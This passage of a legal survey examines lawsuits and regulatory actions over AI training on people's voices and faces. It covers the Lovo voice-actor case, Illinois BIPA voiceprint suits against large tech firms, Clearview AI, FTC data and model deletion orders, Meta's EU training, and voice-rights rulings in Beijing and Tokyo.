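| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were the service the actors sold, not a brand, and Lovo had advertised them as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim, and the actors had not lost money they had paid out |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law replaces these claims |

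The fraud claim failed, although the actors say Lovo never meant to keep its promises, because New York law treats an insincere promise that is part of a contract as a breach of the contract, not as a separate fraud. The actors therefore depended heavily on their written messages. Fiverr's standard terms let a buyer use a voice recording "forever and for any purpose" except in advertisements, and Lovo argued that this allowed training. Oetken found it plausible that the chats had overridden those terms, and added in a footnote that making test scripts for radio "self-evidently" does not include making commercial AI models. An actor who delivered the same recording without asking questions would have had a much weaker case.

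That footnote is the closest the opinion comes to a ruling on consent to training, but in it Oetken decided only that the actors' account was plausible. He dismissed the training claim itself because the actors had not described, even in general terms, how training copies a recording. He acknowledged that this is hard for outsiders when the software is secret, and suggested that they could rely on general information about AI.

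The Civil Rights Law claim does not depend on copyright or fame, because the law protects the voice of "any living person". Lovo argued that the claim came too late because the law allows only one year from first publication to sue. Oetken thought the deadline might start again whenever the software produced a new clip in the actors' voices. If other courts agree, suing over a voice clone will be much easier than suing over an old photograph.

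The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, according to *lerhman v lovo* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits. Lovo then went into liquidation. On 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the claim, Oetken paused the case. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its debts at $17,788. The debt figure can hardly include much for the actors, who may recover little even if they win. Whoever sells off Lovo's property may also have to decide what happens to its software.

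*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a legal blog post, treats the opinion partly as a warning to companies about "not contracting properly with people you don't employ". A better contract would have protected Lovo, but it would have helped the actors only if it had also disclosed the clones.

### Nine lawsuits over public recordings

Lovo knew whose voices it had because it had hired the actors. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung, none of which had hired them as voice models. The plaintiffs include the Chicago broadcast journalist Carol Marin, the podcaster Yohance Lacour and the narrator Lindsey Dorcus. Their law firm, Loevy + Loevy, calls the companies' conduct one of the largest violations of biometric privacy ever.

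The plaintiffs rely mainly on BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law. They allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from recordings taken from the internet and other sources to build commercial voice systems, without notice, written consent or a published schedule for destroying the data. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the Google products involved, including the assistant Gemini Live and NotebookLM's podcast generator, Audio Overviews. The narrators say publishers now use Google's synthetic speech in place of human readers. The plaintiffs want damages and the destruction of their voiceprints.

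BIPA has advantages over copyright for people in recordings. A narrator often does not own the copyright in the audiobook, and an AI company can defend copying as fair use. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that biometric claims could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. He was discussing suits that independent musicians had filed against Google and the music generators Suno and Udio (made by Uncharted Labs).

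Apple's Personal Voice feature lets users make a synthetic copy of their own voice, and it keeps the recording and training on the device. Loevy + Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) contends that Apple gave these protections to its users but none of them to the people whose recordings had already trained the underlying models. If that is true, Apple cannot easily argue that asking for consent was technically impossible. It could still argue that asking thousands of strangers is much harder than asking the owner of a phone.

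Loevy + Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) uses Meta's earlier cases against it, listing settlements of $68.5 million over Instagram and $1.4 billion with Texas in 2024, the latter under a state law that also covers voiceprints. The settlements make it hard for Meta to claim that it did not know such laws existed, though they do not prove that it broke the law then or now. Whether Meta knew could matter for the damages, which BIPA raises for reckless or intentional violations.

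### Were the recordings used at all?

The companies first argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that anyone trained on their recordings. Apple's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). Meta called the claim incorrect and said it tells people how it uses their data.

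The plaintiffs largely concede that they are inferring that their recordings were used. MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training* notes that they typically make the allegation on "information and belief" and acknowledge that the companies have not disclosed their exact sources. PYMNTS quotes the plaintiffs' reasoning in the Google case, which is that Google's own documents describe long, professionally produced studio recordings of one speaker as best for training, and that their recordings fit this description. That makes the use plausible, but many thousands of other recordings fit it too.

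Developers' secrecy keeps people from learning that recordings of them were used, and a judge may then dismiss their case because they know too little about that use. If the case survives, Google would have to search its own records, which no auditor can make it do. Only the defendant has a list of the recordings, so a judge shouldn't require one at the start. But if being available online were enough, nearly anyone with a podcast could sue every large developer. A sensible compromise would be a short exchange of documents limited to whether the named recordings are in the training data.

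Google and Meta asked in late July for the voice actors' suits against them to be dismissed, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August the nine cases were before seven judges in Chicago, and Apple had asked for a single judge to take them all. So far, the reported decisions that bear on the plaintiffs' theory come from other cases.

### Does training extract a voiceprint?

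The plaintiffs must also show that the companies measured their voices in a way that could identify them, because a recording alone is not a voiceprint. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a company blog post, Google argues that the plaintiffs have not alleged facts showing this. Whether the companies took such measurements probably depends on which step of development a court examines.

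The plaintiffs' case is strongest when it concerns how developers prepare the data. A developer who cuts up a podcast often uses software to work out who is speaking when, and this software commonly represents each voice as a list of numbers and compares the lists. Such a list is close to what "voiceprint" ordinarily means, even if the developer deletes it an hour later and never learns the speaker's name.

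Some voice generators also contain a component that turns a sample of speech into numbers describing the speaker, and the developer runs it on each recording during training. This also measures an individual voice, though to reproduce it rather than to recognise anyone. The plaintiffs' argument is weakest for speech recognisers, because developers want them to write down the same words whoever says them.

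The plaintiffs go further and claim that the voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of Google's finished models. Kim and colleagues' VoiceBox casts doubt on this as a general claim, because it imitated people almost equally well whether or not it had trained on them. So if a model could reproduce Marin's voice, that would not prove that it had stored a measurement of her voice, or even that she was in the training data. Evidence that the model produced her voice without being given a sample of it would be much stronger.

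A ruling that Law360 reported in June 2026 helps the plaintiffs on what counts as a voiceprint. An Illinois woman had sued Meta over the audio functions of Facebook and Messenger. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, Meta replied that BIPA does not cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used hers to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, who had asked in the ConverseNow case what that company was capable of doing with its calls, refused to end the lawsuit against Meta. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that she found the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify the woman. If what a company could do with a voice is enough for BIPA to apply, developers cannot defend themselves merely by saying they had no interest in who was speaking.

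Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Chicago judge dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service used at university events, because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the service collected biometric data.

The plaintiffs in a case over Amazon's Alexa had switched on Voice ID, a feature that recognises individual speakers. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the case to proceed as a class action for 1.2 million people, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, so at $1,000 each the class could claim $1.2 billion. Certifying the class did not decide whether Amazon broke the law.

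An earlier ruling in the Alexa litigation bears on how companies word their notices. Amazon had told users that Alexa would learn their voices and recognise them, and argued that any reasonable person would have understood what that involved. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* reports that the judge called it "a close call" but let the claim continue because Amazon had not specifically said that it was collecting a voiceprint. On that reading, the general terms that Meta relied on to defeat the California voiceprint suit in September 2026 would not be enough in Illinois. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, notes that a separate BIPA case against Meta continues.

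### Where the training happened

Companies also argue that they are in the wrong court. In January, Suno (2026) asked a judge to dismiss the musicians' suit on the grounds that the company had too little connection with Illinois, or to move it elsewhere. In June, Google (2026) also asked a judge to dismiss the musicians' case against it. *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) maps the cases at the end of May, most of them in Chicago and a few in California and Washington State.

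David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, sued Google in California, where it is based. He says the male voice in NotebookLM's generated podcasts is his. Google told the Washington Post that it had based the voice on a paid professional actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge rejected Google's preliminary objection in October 2026, so the case can proceed and the parties can exchange evidence on whose recordings Google used.

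The outcomes of several earlier cases over faces had depended on location. After IBM published Diversity in Faces, a dataset of Flickr pictures, Illinois residents sued IBM and companies that had obtained copies. In 2020 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss most of the claims against IBM, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. He held that people could sue over the collection of their face measurements without consent, but could not sue in federal court over IBM's failure to publish a schedule for destroying those measurements. So the case continued past its first stage even though photographers had posted the pictures under an open licence.

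The suits against Microsoft and Amazon also began well for the people pictured. A judge in Washington State refused to dismiss the suits in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric training data privacy suit to go ahead*. But in October 2022, after reviewing the evidence, he granted both companies summary judgment because their use of the dataset had not taken place primarily in Illinois. A suit over the face recognition company Clarifai's use of pictures from the dating site OkCupid had failed in 2021 because the Illinois court had no jurisdiction over Clarifai.

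These suits showed that a person's protection can depend on where an employee downloaded a file, which the person can neither know nor control. The Illinois voice suits could fail for the same reason if the companies show that they processed the audio outside Illinois. The suits over the pictures did not establish whether training on them was lawful.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of pictures from websites, computed measurements of the faces in them and sold a search service, mainly to the police. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links. The database is used mainly for search rather than training, but it raised the question of consent for scraped faces more directly than any training case.

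The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020. Clearview replied that the pictures were public and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered its use of them. In August 2021 an Illinois state judge rejected that defence and let the case proceed. The parties settled in May 2022, and Clearview agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. It also agreed to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces, but they have to send Clearview a photograph to do so.

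A federal class action over the same database ended in a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the class received the value of a 23 per cent share in the company, then estimated at about $52 million. The people whose face images Clearview collected without consent therefore benefit if the company does well. A group of state attorneys general objected to the deal, partly because it did not stop Clearview's conduct.

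Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million under the GDPR. They held that it had no legal basis for using people's faces, and ordered it to stop or to delete the data. Clearview denies that European law applies to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines. A tribunal overturned the British regulator's 2022 order on jurisdictional grounds, but a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025. The regulators made clear that people do not consent to this use just because their pictures are public, but Europeans' faces remain in the database.

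### Orders to delete data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had more success because it deals with companies based in the US. Its settlements bind companies for years, though they are not court findings of fault.

Everalbum ran an app called Ever that stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but that most users outside a few places, including Illinois and the European Union, had no such choice until April 2019. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses. It kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts.

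Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those pictures, the face measurements of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs or videos. The last requirement was the most important, because a company that deletes only the data keeps the models it built with them. The settlement included no fine, and the company, by then called Paravision, said that its latest model no longer used the photographs, and a deletion order affects a company much less once it has replaced the model.

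In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that it sometimes kept the transcripts even then. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed to delete inactive child profiles. It also agreed not to create or improve any model with voice recordings that people had asked it to delete. Unlike Everalbum, Amazon did not have to destroy its existing models.

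The FTC accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera company, of training software on customers' videos without their consent. To settle, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete customer videos and face measurements from before 2018, along with anything it had derived from the videos. Some of the people in those videos were presumably visitors and passers-by, who had no account and could not have asked for deletion.

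The FTC has continued to use such terms, but not in every case. In January 2025 it completed an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historical data and products developed from them. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match, over nearly three million user photographs that OkCupid had given to Clarifai in 2014. That settlement prohibits the two companies from misrepresenting how they share personal data and imposes no fine. It does not bind Clarifai, which had trained on the photographs. The people pictured had already lost a case in an Illinois court that was their best chance of a remedy.

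The FTC usually brings these cases on the ground that a company broke a promise or misled its customers. That ground fits Everalbum much better than a scraper that never told anyone anything, so a company with no contact with the people it records may face less risk from the FTC than one that gave them a flawed notice. Children are an exception, because a specific law requires parental consent. When the FTC revised the rule under that law in 2025, it added voiceprints to the data covered and explained that passing a child's data to others for AI training is not integral to a service and needs separate consent from a parent. The FCC's rule that relay services may not keep conversations, which it enforced against CaptionCall, also applies whether or not a company made a promise.

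### Meta's European users

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It notified users and offered them a form to object. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began, raising the question of whether users must agree before a company trains on their posts.

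The court refused the urgent application on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. After a preliminary examination, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The decision was final in the urgent proceedings, but it was not a full judgment on whether the training complied with the GDPR.

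The decision supports notice and opt-out over consent, at least for people who have an account and receive the message. It is much less convincing for other people who appear in the posts. Meta warned in its explanation of the objection form that it might still process information about people who object, such as when they appear in a picture someone else shares. For example, a public wedding album could include a man who objected and a woman who never joined Facebook, and only the person who posted it could make it private.

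### Voice rights in Beijing and Tokyo

Courts in China and Japan have recognised rights in a voice, but the facts of the cases differ in a way that matters for consent. The plaintiff in the Beijing case, a voice artist named Yin, had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright. The company passed the recordings to a software company, which used them to make and sell a synthetic voice. Yin later heard the voice in works circulating on apps.

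The Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that owning a recording does not include the right to let others use the speaker's voice in AI, which required Yin's permission. The court held that Chinese law protects a synthetic voice if the public can connect it with a particular person by its tone and manner of speaking. It ordered the media and software companies to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), and the software company and an app operator to apologise. Of these cases, this ruling most clearly separates permission to record from permission to replicate. The same reasoning would have helped Gayanne Potter only in part, since her contract with ReadSpeaker mentioned synthetic speech.

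Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese anime actor known for his deep voice, sued over a TikTok account that had used a similar voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The account had more than 200,000 subscribers. The defence argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like his, and that the videos had not damaged his reputation. Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court found that the account had infringed his publicity rights by using his voice with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal. She describes the ruling as the first recognition in Japan of a right to one's voice.

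The Tokyo case was about the use of a clone, so the court did not have to decide which recordings the software had learned from, or whether anyone had asked Tsuda for consent to train on his voice. He would presumably have won even if the account holder had cloned his voice with a system trained entirely on volunteers. A developer could also train on every episode he has recorded without infringing this right, as long as nobody used the result to exploit his voice.

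The two courts also protect different people. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice "symbolic of individual personality", but the right she applied depends on the voice's power to attract customers, which favours celebrities. The Beijing court protected a working voice artist because listeners could recognise her. A speaker paid a small fee to read sentences into an app would have a better chance of protection under the Beijing approach, provided that someone who knew the voice heard the clone.

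Tsuda did not get the deletion order he wanted because the account had already closed. His demand covered the videos but not the software that produced the voice.
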